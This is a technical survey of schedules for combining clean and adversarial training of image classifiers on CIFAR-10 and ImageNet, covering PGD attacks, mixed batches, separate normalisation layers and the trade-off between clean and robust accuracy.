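# Scheduling clean and adversarial training: mixed batches, delayed switches and alternating epochs

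## Clean training, adversarial training and the ways to combine them

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. The developer alters each input, within set limits, to raise the model's error, then trains the model to label the altered input correctly. Clean training uses the original inputs. One training run can combine both, and a schedule sets when each is used. Many experiments on schedules use CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

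### One image and two losses

Take one photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$, "frog". It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these numbers and its parameters $\theta$ it computes a probability for each of the ten classes. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures the error on this picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability for "frog". Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small over the distribution $D$ of images and labels:

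$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

This objective does not constrain the model's output on images that lie very close to $x$ but outside the data, so small changes to an image can make the model mislabel it. The RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. The attack may change each colour value by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

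Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. This set and its limit make up the threat model. For the limit of 8/255, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every $\delta$ whose 3,072 entries all lie between −8/255 and +8/255. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also requires $x+\delta$ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The inner maximisation is the attack, and its solution is the adversarial example. The outer minimisation is the training.

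No efficient method solves the inner problem exactly (it is NP-hard), so in practice researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write the update as

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

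The search starts from a random $\delta^{(0)}$ inside the limits. At each step, the gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each of the 3,072 values would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection clips any value outside the limits. The common CIFAR-10 setting is a limit of 8/255, a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255 and ten steps.

If a single colour value starts at +5, in units of 1/255, and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 7 and then to 9, which the projection cuts back to 8, where it stays. If the gradient stays negative, the value passes through 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7 and reaches −8 on the seventh step. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20 and the interval is only 16 wide, so the search can reach either end from any start.

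The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is an older attack that needs less computation. It takes one step of the full size, $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the perturbation.

Once PGD has found its $\delta$, the outer step is ordinary training on $x+\delta$ with the label "frog", treating $\delta$ as a constant rather than differentiating through the search. How well the procedure works therefore depends on whether ten steps find a $\delta$ close to the worst case. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and compared the final losses. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD is hard to beat for an attacker who relies on gradients. As Mądry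 and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out rare, isolated changes with much higher loss.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same percentage after an attack has altered the images, and it means little without the name of the attack and its limit. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on PGD examples and then tested it against attacks with a limit of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 82.92%, and its robust accuracy was 51.81% under 10-step PGD, 50.34% under 100-step PGD and 46.74% under AutoAttack.

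A five-point gap between a model's accuracy under weaker and stronger attacks is unremarkable. A much larger gap suggests gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients give the attack no useful direction. This apparent robustness vanishes under a stronger attack. Gowal and colleagues found that MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks. In one extreme case, a large network trained with MART scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD and 60.63% under a stronger suite of attacks. They also warn that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces gradient masking unless the developer takes special care.

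Wang and colleagues state that adversarial training often makes models more robust but less accurate on clean data than standard training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy by comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models trailed ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy, and the best ordinary model of any architecture by 12.01 points. Many of the same-or-similar comparisons relied on a related architecture, but the 41 exact matches gave nearly the same gap, 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, the average gap to similar architectures was 17.47 points.

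The best results have still improved a great deal. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was only about one point below the ordinary network's 94.78%, but that gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust model is far larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

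One explanation for the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from constructed data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as an informal theorem that there are distributions on which a classifier can reach high clean accuracy by combining many weak clues, but no robust classifier can use them. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 and there are 900 features, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 900 has noise of only 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.2 toward the wrong label, accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Suppose the data also contain one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and that a shift of 0.2 cannot overturn. The sensible robust classifier uses that feature alone and scores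 95% with or without the attack, almost five points below the clean accuracy of the average. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Ilyas and colleagues with the corresponding claim about learned features, that some are useful for clean classification but sensitive to small perturbations.

Another line of theory attributes the problem to the classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, point out that earlier proofs of incompatibility concern simple families, such as linear classifiers. For two-class problems and a fully flexible classifier, they prove that the robust decision boundary stays close to the ideal one. The distance between them grows at most like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or like $\epsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth. This bound on distance does not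 directly give classification accuracy. Even by the paper's optimistic rule of thumb, the finite-data version of the result needs more than $1/\epsilon^{d}$ examples in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, that number has over 4,600 digits at $\epsilon$ = 8/255.

So the theory allows a model to be both accurate and robust, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. More data helps with both. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, their standard network's clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93% and its robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. The trade-off between the two accuracies therefore depends on the data, the network and the training procedure, which includes the schedule.

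### The parts of a training run

A batch is the group of images used for one update of the parameters. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With batches of 128 images, one CIFAR-10 epoch takes 391 updates, and a typical run of 200 epochs takes about 78,000. A block is a series of consecutive updates or epochs that all use one kind of data, clean or adversarial.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Training usually starts with a high rate and then lowers it sharply in one or more learning-rate drops. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, divide the rate by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

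After the first learning-rate drop, adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, with drops at epochs 100 and 150. Test error under ten-step PGD at 8/255 reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust performance on the training images kept improving. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline in a ResNet-18. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the effect is milder at a perturbation limit of 2/255.

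Robust overfitting complicates comparisons between schedules. Rice and colleagues found that stopping plain PGD training at its best epoch matched nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms. Likewise, a schedule that uses adversarial examples in fewer late epochs might beat full adversarial training at the final epoch only because it overfits less. Comparisons therefore need results from both the best and last epochs of each run.

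### The adversarial share

The adversarial share, written $\lambda(t)$, is the weight of adversarial examples in the update at time $t$. It runs from 0 for clean data only to 1 for adversarial data only. At time $t$ the training program takes a step to reduce

$$(1-\lambda(t))\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda(t)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

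Setting $\lambda=0$ throughout gives ordinary training, and setting $\lambda=1$ throughout gives the method of Mądry and colleagues. The schedules in between differ only in the shape of $\lambda(t)$. In the table, $t$ counts epochs from 0 and $T$ is the length of the run. $S$ is the switch point, the epoch when training changes from clean to adversarial examples. $R$ is the epoch when a clean-last run returns to clean data, and $B$ is the length of a block.

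| Schedule | Adversarial share $\lambda(t)$ | Average share over the run | Data in the last updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (mixed batches) | $c$ at all times, with $0<c<1$ | $c$ | both |
| Clean first | 0 for $t<S$, then 1 | $1-S/T$ | adversarial |
| Square wave (alternating epochs or blocks) | 0 if $\lfloor t/B\rfloor$ is even, 1 if it is odd | about 1/2 | whichever block comes last |
| Clean last | 1 for $t<R$, then 0 | $R/T$ | clean |

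A constant share can come from weighting the two losses or from drawing clean and adversarial examples at random in fixed proportions. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a clean example with probability $M/(M+N)$ and otherwise one of $N$ attack strengths, so the adversarial share is $N/(M+N)$. On average, the two methods give the same gradient if the network treats each image separately. Batch normalisation layers break this condition because they rescale features by the mean and variance of the current batch during training, so the make-up of the batch affects every image in it. At test time they use running averages instead.

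*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) is the standard example of training on clean data first. Its method, "delayed adversarial training", switches to adversarial training at a tunable point $S$.

Some schedules vary the strength of the attack and keep the share of adversarial examples fixed. In the periodic scheme of *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), the perturbation limit rises gradually to its target, and on CIFAR-10 it resets after epochs 100 and 150. At a limit of zero, the adversarial example is identical to the clean one, so training is equivalent to clean training at that point. For most of its course, though, such a scheme trains on weak attacks, unlike a square-wave schedule, which switches directly between clean examples and full-strength attacks.

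With $c=1/2$, $S=R=T/2$ and an even number of blocks, all four schedules in the table have the same average share. They can still end at different models, because the order of the data can matter even when the amounts are equal. A toy model with one parameter shows this. Its clean loss is smallest at $\theta=0$ and its adversarial loss at $\theta=1$, with equal curvature. Under a constant share of one half, $\theta$ settles at 0.5. Given enough time in each phase, clean first ends near 1 and clean last near 0. The result of the square wave depends on its block length. If each update closes 1% of the distance to the current target, blocks of 10 updates keep $\theta$ between about 0.47 and 0.53, while blocks of 391 updates, one CIFAR-10 epoch, swing it between 0.02 and 0.98. These figures are not predictions for CIFAR-10, since a real network has millions of parameters and no single minimum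 for either loss.

Every schedule should therefore be assessed for its effect on clean accuracy, compared with ordinary training and with full adversarial training, and for its effect on robust accuracy, both against the attack used in training and against others. An unseen attack is one whose type or strength did not occur in training. For a model trained at 8/255, an attack at 16/255 has an unseen strength, and an attack that rotates the image or limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each value is of an unseen type. AutoAttack at 8/255 does not count as unseen for such a model, because it searches the same set of changes as the training attack, only more thoroughly. It mainly tests whether the robust accuracy measured with PGD was too high.

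## Mixing clean and adversarial examples in each batch

The simplest constant schedule uses both clean and adversarial examples in every update. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and his co-authors gave the loss on each clean image and the loss on its adversarial version equal weight throughout training. But equal weights do not give the two losses equal influence. Suppose the model assigns the correct label, "frog", a probability of 0.9 on the clean photograph and 0.3 on the adversarial one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's score for "frog" has a size of one minus the probability, so it is 0.1 for the clean image and seven times as large, 0.7, for the adversarial one. As long as the model does worse on adversarial examples, an equal-weight loss is closer to full adversarial training than its weights suggest.

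### Replacing images and adding copies

Two different designs go by the name of mixed training. One replaces part of the batch. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took a batch of $m$ images, altered $k$ of them and left the others clean, so each image appeared in only one form. Their loss gives every adversarial example $x_i^{adv}$ a weight $w$ relative to a clean one:

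$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+wk}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{clean}}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{i\in\text{adv}}L(\theta,x_i^{adv},y_i)\Big)$$

If a batch of $m$ images contains $k$ adversarial ones, each weighted $w$ relative to a clean image, the adversarial images carry $wk/((m-k)+wk)$ of the total weight in the loss. Kurakin and colleagues used $m=32$, $k=16$ and $w=0.3$, so half of the images in each batch were adversarial, but they carried only 4.8/20.8 of the weight, or 23%.

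The other design keeps every clean image and adds an adversarial copy of each, so 32 images become a batch of 64. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) uses this design. Removing clean images from such a batch doesn't change the number of adversarial examples per update, whereas under replacement each additional clean image takes the place of an adversarial one.

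A mixed batch saves computing time over full adversarial training only if clean images replace some of the adversarial ones. If a forward and backward computation on one image counts as one unit of work, full adversarial training on 128 photographs with a ten-step attack needs 1,280 units for the attack and 128 for the update, or 1,408 in all. Training on both a clean and an adversarial copy of each photograph raises the total to 1,536, which is 9% more. Replacing half of the adversarial images with clean ones lowers it to 768, with 640 for the attack and 128 for the update, which is 45% less than full adversarial training.

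### One-step attacks on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after earlier work on much smaller data sets. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional image network, for about 150,000 updates, using only clean images for the first 10,000. Their training attack took a single full-size step towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They drew a new perturbation limit for each image, from 0 to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed limit became robust only at that limit.

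The table shows the results for increasing values of $k$. The test attack is the same one-step attack used in training. The second column gives the adversarial share, assuming $w$ stayed at 0.3 in every run.

| Adversarial images in a batch of 32 | Adversarial share | Clean accuracy | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
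| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Including four adversarial images in each batch, with about 4% of the weight, more than doubled accuracy under attack without reducing clean accuracy. Using more than sixteen barely changed robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose $k=16$ adversarial images per batch as a reasonable compromise.

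That choice depends on a weak test attack. Against an attack that took many small steps towards the least likely class, a model trained this way had an accuracy of 29.1% at a limit of 2/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, compared with 23.3% and 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against an iterative attack that raises the loss on the true label, the adversarially trained model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every limit, for instance 23.2% against 25.9% at 16/255.

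Kurakin and colleagues report this failure but do not explain it. A likely reason is that the two kinds of attack search differently. A one-step attack moves the full distance at once, so training corrects the model only at the few points where such steps land. An iterative attack can change direction along the way and reach other parts of the allowed set where the model is still wrong.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that a model can adapt closely to its training attack. When they trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked at 8/255, so the attack made the images easier to classify. They call this label leaking. The attack uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, and they believe that the model learns to recognise the change and infer the label from it. Label leaking cannot explain the failure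 against iterative attacks, because it disappears when the training attack does not use the true label, and the least-likely-class attack does not use it.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also reports an attempt to train on iterative adversarial examples, which took a lot of computation, significantly reduced clean accuracy and produced no robustness. Mądry and colleagues later trained robust models on smaller data sets with PGD, an iterative attack that is stronger because it uses random starting points.

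### Reasons to keep or drop the clean images

Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples alone, which follows directly from their objective. The unmodified image is itself a member of the attacker's set, with $\delta=0$, so

$$L(\theta,x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

A model with a low worst-case loss must also have a low clean loss, so a separate clean term is unnecessary if only the worst case matters.

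However, the inequality gives only an upper bound. If the worst-case loss on the frog is 1.2, the clean loss may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.2, and nothing in the objective pushes it towards the lower end. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) kept the clean images when they scaled PGD training up to ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, because they found that a sum of the clean and adversarial losses performed better than the min-max objective and helped to maintain clean accuracy. Their results tables contain no model trained on adversarial images alone, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

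Kannan and colleagues found that the mixed model was not very robust, with a lowest accuracy of 3.9% across a set of attacks with at most ten steps and a limit of 16/255. They then added a penalty on the squared distance between the model's logits (its raw class scores) for a clean image and for its adversarial copy. This method, called adversarial logit pairing, needs the copying design because both versions of an image must be present. It raised accuracy under the same attacks to 27.9%, with clean accuracy at 72%.

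The gain disappeared under a longer attack. Xie and Yuille trained a network with settings close to those of Kannan and colleagues, and it reached 38.1% accuracy under 10-step PGD but 2.1% under 2,000-step PGD. They also cite an independent test by Engstrom and colleagues in which the original method had 0% accuracy. When Xie and Yuille changed the settings one at a time, only the strength of the training attack had a large effect. Increasing the training attack from 10 steps to 30 raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%.

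### How many clean images to keep

Xie and Yuille ran the most detailed test of the proportion of clean images. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet for 110 epochs, using a 30-step PGD attack with a limit of 16/255. The attack was targeted, meaning it tried to make the model choose a specific wrong class, drawn at random. Kannan and colleagues explain that researchers prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by turning one dog breed into a very similar one, which is hardly meaningful. Targeted attacks are easier to resist, so these results are not comparable with those for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

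Xie and Yuille included a full set of adversarial images in every batch and varied only the percentage of their clean counterparts. The shares below assume that all images in a batch had equal weight.

| Clean images kept | Adversarial share | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD | 500-step PGD | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
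| 80% | 56% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 63% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 71% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 83% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

An ordinary network scored 78.9% on clean images. Mixing in all the clean images lowered that score by less than one point, while dropping them all lowered it by 16.6 points. The fully mixed model also had higher robust accuracy under a ten-step attack, at 56.2% against 52.5%, but that result was misleading. At 2,000 steps its accuracy fell to 20.9%, while the model trained without clean images still had 39.2%, only 0.4 points lower than at 500 steps.

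Robust accuracy did not change smoothly across the intermediate ratios. Under the longest attack, it was lowest, at 15.3%, with 60% of the clean images kept, and it rose only when fewer were kept. Each setting has only one figure, so it is hard to say whether the dip is real or due to random variation in training. The first three models' accuracy was also still dropping by several points between 500 and 2,000 attack steps, so even the longest attack may overstate their robust accuracy.

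Mixed training also depended much more on the strength of the training attack. When training used 5 attack steps instead of 30, the fully mixed model had 0.0% accuracy under 2,000-step PGD. The model trained without clean images dropped only from 39.2% to 35.9%, and its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 67.0%. Weakening the training attack is thus an alternative to mixing for raising clean accuracy. Keeping 20% of the clean images gave 68.0% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy at 30 attack steps. The five-step model without clean images had one point lower clean accuracy and almost four points higher robust accuracy, with roughly a sixth of the attack computation.

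A CIFAR-10 experiment indirectly shows a similar trade-off when clean examples replace adversarial ones. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and gave the attack a wrong label for a fraction of each batch. If a picture of a frog is labeled "truck", for example, the attack makes it look less like a truck, which usually leaves it well inside the region the model labels "frog". The model then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. The researchers interpret this as replacing some adversarial examples with clean ones, although the altered pictures only resemble clean ones and may be even easier to classify. As the fraction increased from 5% to 50%, clean accuracy rose steadily and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell steadily.

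### Separate normalisation layers

The smooth trade-off in that experiment is what one would expect from a change in the adversarial share. The collapse on ImageNet under long attacks is not, and Xie and Yuille looked for its cause in batch normalisation. For each feature $h$ in a network, such a layer computes

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned parameters. Suppose a feature has mean 0 on clean images and mean 1 on adversarial ones, with variance 1 in both groups. In an evenly mixed batch the pooled mean is 0.5 and the pooled variance 1.25. Before scale and shift, the clean images end up centred on −0.45 and the adversarial ones on +0.45, and neither group has the zero mean and unit variance that the layer is supposed to provide.

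Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that a network with pooled normalisation statistics fails to learn one representation for both. To test this, they gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all convolutional filters between them. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier advised the opposite, having found it important to put both kinds of image in each batch. Their network had only one set of normalisation layers, so its running averages had to serve both kinds at test time.

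With two sets, the results depended on which set the network used at test time. With the adversarial set, it had 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 38.3% under 2,000-step PGD, almost matching the 39.2% from training without clean images. With the clean set, it reached about 79.3% on clean images, slightly above the ordinary network.

The 79.3% clean accuracy and 38.3% robust accuracy come from different paths through the network, so no single model has both. A user who receives an image does not know whether someone has attacked it, and so does not know which path to use. If a detector chose the path, an attacker could also try to fool the detector. Choosing the wrong path can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 with two sets of layers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and its clean path scored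 94.91% on clean images and 0.10% under AutoAttack.

Averaging the outputs of the two paths does not make the network both accurate and robust. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, sent each ImageNet picture through both paths of a ResNet-26 and took a weighted mean of the logits. With all the weight on the clean path, clean accuracy was 69.71% and robust accuracy was zero under APGD-CE, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. To reach 6.27% robust accuracy, they had to put 90% of the weight on the adversarial path, which reduced clean accuracy to 57.08%.

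Xie and Yuille found one option with a single path, group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each image separately, so the other images in the batch have no effect. The fully mixed network with group normalisation had 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% accuracy under 2,000-step PGD, the best result for mixing in their experiments. Its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than that of the batch-normalised network trained on adversarial images alone, and its robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower. However, they did not list a result for a group-normalised network trained without clean images, so some or all of the gain may come from the normalisation rather than the mixing.

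Other changes had effects of similar size. When Xie and Yuille trained on adversarial images alone, normalising with the running averages during the last ten epochs, as at test time, raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. Trained the same way, the much deeper ResNet-638 reached 67.2% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy without clean images.

### Separate layers used for clean accuracy

If pooling the statistics of clean and adversarial images is harmful, separating them should improve clean accuracy too. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* with a method called AdvProp, which treats adversarial images as extra training data with their own normalisation layers. After training, it discards those layers and classifies every test image using the clean images' normalisation layers. Because the goal is clean accuracy, the method doesn't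 need an oracle to identify adversarial images at test time.

The ImageNet experiments used five-step PGD with a limit of 4/255. For ResNet-152, ordinary mixing lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 77.0%, while AdvProp raised it to 79.8%. Both runs used equal numbers of clean images and PGD examples, so the difference in accuracy came from the normalisation layers.

The difference between ordinary mixing and AdvProp nearly vanished in a larger and more modern network. EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.5% with clean training, 85.1% with ordinary mixing and 85.2% with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning one representation for both kinds of image. As evidence, they report that clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower through the adversarial set of layers than through the clean set in the smallest EfficientNet, but 1.9 points lower in B7. Size alone cannot fully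 explain the result, because ordinary mixing still lowered ResNet-200's accuracy by 1.4 points. AdvProp also improved accuracy on corrupted images.

These results widen the range of estimates for what ordinary mixing costs on ImageNet:

| Experiment | Network | Training attack | Clean training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 | one step, up to 16/255 | 78.2% | 77.6% |
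| Xie and Yuille | ResNet-152 | 30-step targeted PGD, 16/255 | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 5-step PGD, 4/255 | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | EfficientNet-B7 | 5-step PGD, 4/255 | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10-step untargeted PGD, 8/255 | 76.1% | 59.3% |

The loss of clean accuracy does not follow the size of the perturbation limit. The largest loss, almost 17 points, came at 8/255 with an untargeted attack, which makes harder training examples than one that targets a random class. A small loss can also be a sign of weak robustness. The mixed models of Kurakin and colleagues and of Xie and Yuille kept nearly all of their clean accuracy, but both turned out to be far less robust than attacks with few steps had indicated.

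### Networks without normalisation

Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation. Their method, NoFrost, uses a type of ResNet that stays stable by rescaling its weights instead of its features. They trained the network on ImageNet, weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally.

With a ResNet-50 design, NoFrost had 74.06% clean accuracy, 2.00 points less than an ordinary network. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 22.45% under 20-step PGD and 9.36% under a fast version of AutoAttack. The mixed model with batch normalisation was worse on all three measures, with 59.28%, 13.57% and 6.23%. However, NoFrost still misclassified more than nine images in ten under the strongest attack. The same network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD after clean training, so the architecture alone does not make it robust.

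It is doubtful that this supports the two-domain hypothesis, even though removing normalisation also removes the pooled statistics. Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-26 with instance normalisation, which, like group normalisation, treats every image separately. If pooling were the main problem, this network should have done about as well as NoFrost.

| Normalisation in ResNet-26 | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
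|---|---|---|
| Batch | 52.65% | 10.55% |
| Instance | 56.78% | 11.06% |
| None (NoFrost) | 70.13% | 12.24% |

Ending the pooling recovered 4 points of clean accuracy, and removing normalisation entirely recovered another 13, so most of the benefit in this experiment must come from something other than ending the pooling. Wang and colleagues left the search for the best adversarial share to future work. Without a NoFrost model trained on adversarial images alone, nobody can tell how much the clean half of the batch contributed.

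### Two domains or two tasks

Zhang and colleagues directly challenged the two-domain hypothesis. A second set of normalisation layers both separates the statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and adds a second scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with equal weights for the two losses and separated one part at a time. "Path" is the set of normalisation layers used at test time.

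| Statistics | Scale and shift | Path | Clean, 8/255 | 10-step PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pooled | one set | only one | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| separate | two sets | adversarial | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| pooled | two sets | adversarial | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
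| separate | one set | adversarial | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
| separate | one set | clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

The warning from ImageNet also applies to the first row. The ordinary mixed model trailed the two-set model by less than two points under ten-step PGD at 8/255, but by nearly 40 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result also conflicts with an exception made by Xie and Yuille, who found that ordinary mixing could remain robust on ImageNet at a limit of 8/255 and cited earlier work with the same finding on small data sets, including CIFAR-10. It shows that a CIFAR-10 model trained this way can fail even at that limit.

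A second scale and shift restored nearly all of the lost robustness, even with pooled statistics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned parameters matter more than the statistics, and two further experiments support them. First, they normalised adversarial images with the statistics of clean images, and clean images with those of adversarial images. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 22.40%, against 22.51% in the usual arrangement. If each kind of image can use the other's statistics, blending the two should not be disastrous. Second, they re-examined a plot in which Xie and Yuille had shown very different statistics for clean and adversarial images. The two groups had passed through layers with different scales and shifts. With the same scale and shift for both, the statistics nearly coincided, and on an ordinary network adversarial changes moved them about as much as random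 noise of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues propose two tasks rather than two domains, with clean accuracy and robustness competing for the same parameters. If so, other ways of splitting parameters should also work, and they found one that partly did. A network with pooled normalisation but two final classification layers had 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 through its adversarial layer, compared with 0.48% for ordinary mixing. As with separate normalisation, the user must choose which path to use.

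The same view suggests making the tasks agree while keeping a single path. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for the difference between the model's output distributions for a clean image and its adversarial copy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With ordinary mixing at 16/255, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, with 68.86% clean accuracy. Compared with this model, the adversarial path of the two-set network had clean accuracy seven points lower and robust accuracy about one point lower. Adversarial logit pairing uses nearly the same idea, but in Xie and Yuille's experiments it raised robust accuracy only from 20.9% to 23.0%. The data sets, attacks and forms of penalty all differ, so the two results do not establish how much such a penalty can be expected to help.

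The figures at 8/255 don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' description of their work as a thorough refutation of the claims about statistics. Separate statistics with a single scale and shift raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to about 43%, even though no parameter in that network belonged to one task alone. The network's clean path reached 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack, and a user could choose it for every image. At this attack strength, this path has about six points more clean accuracy and four points less under AutoAttack than the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment*, which had a different training set-up. At 16/255 the clean path has no robustness left, so the advantage disappears.

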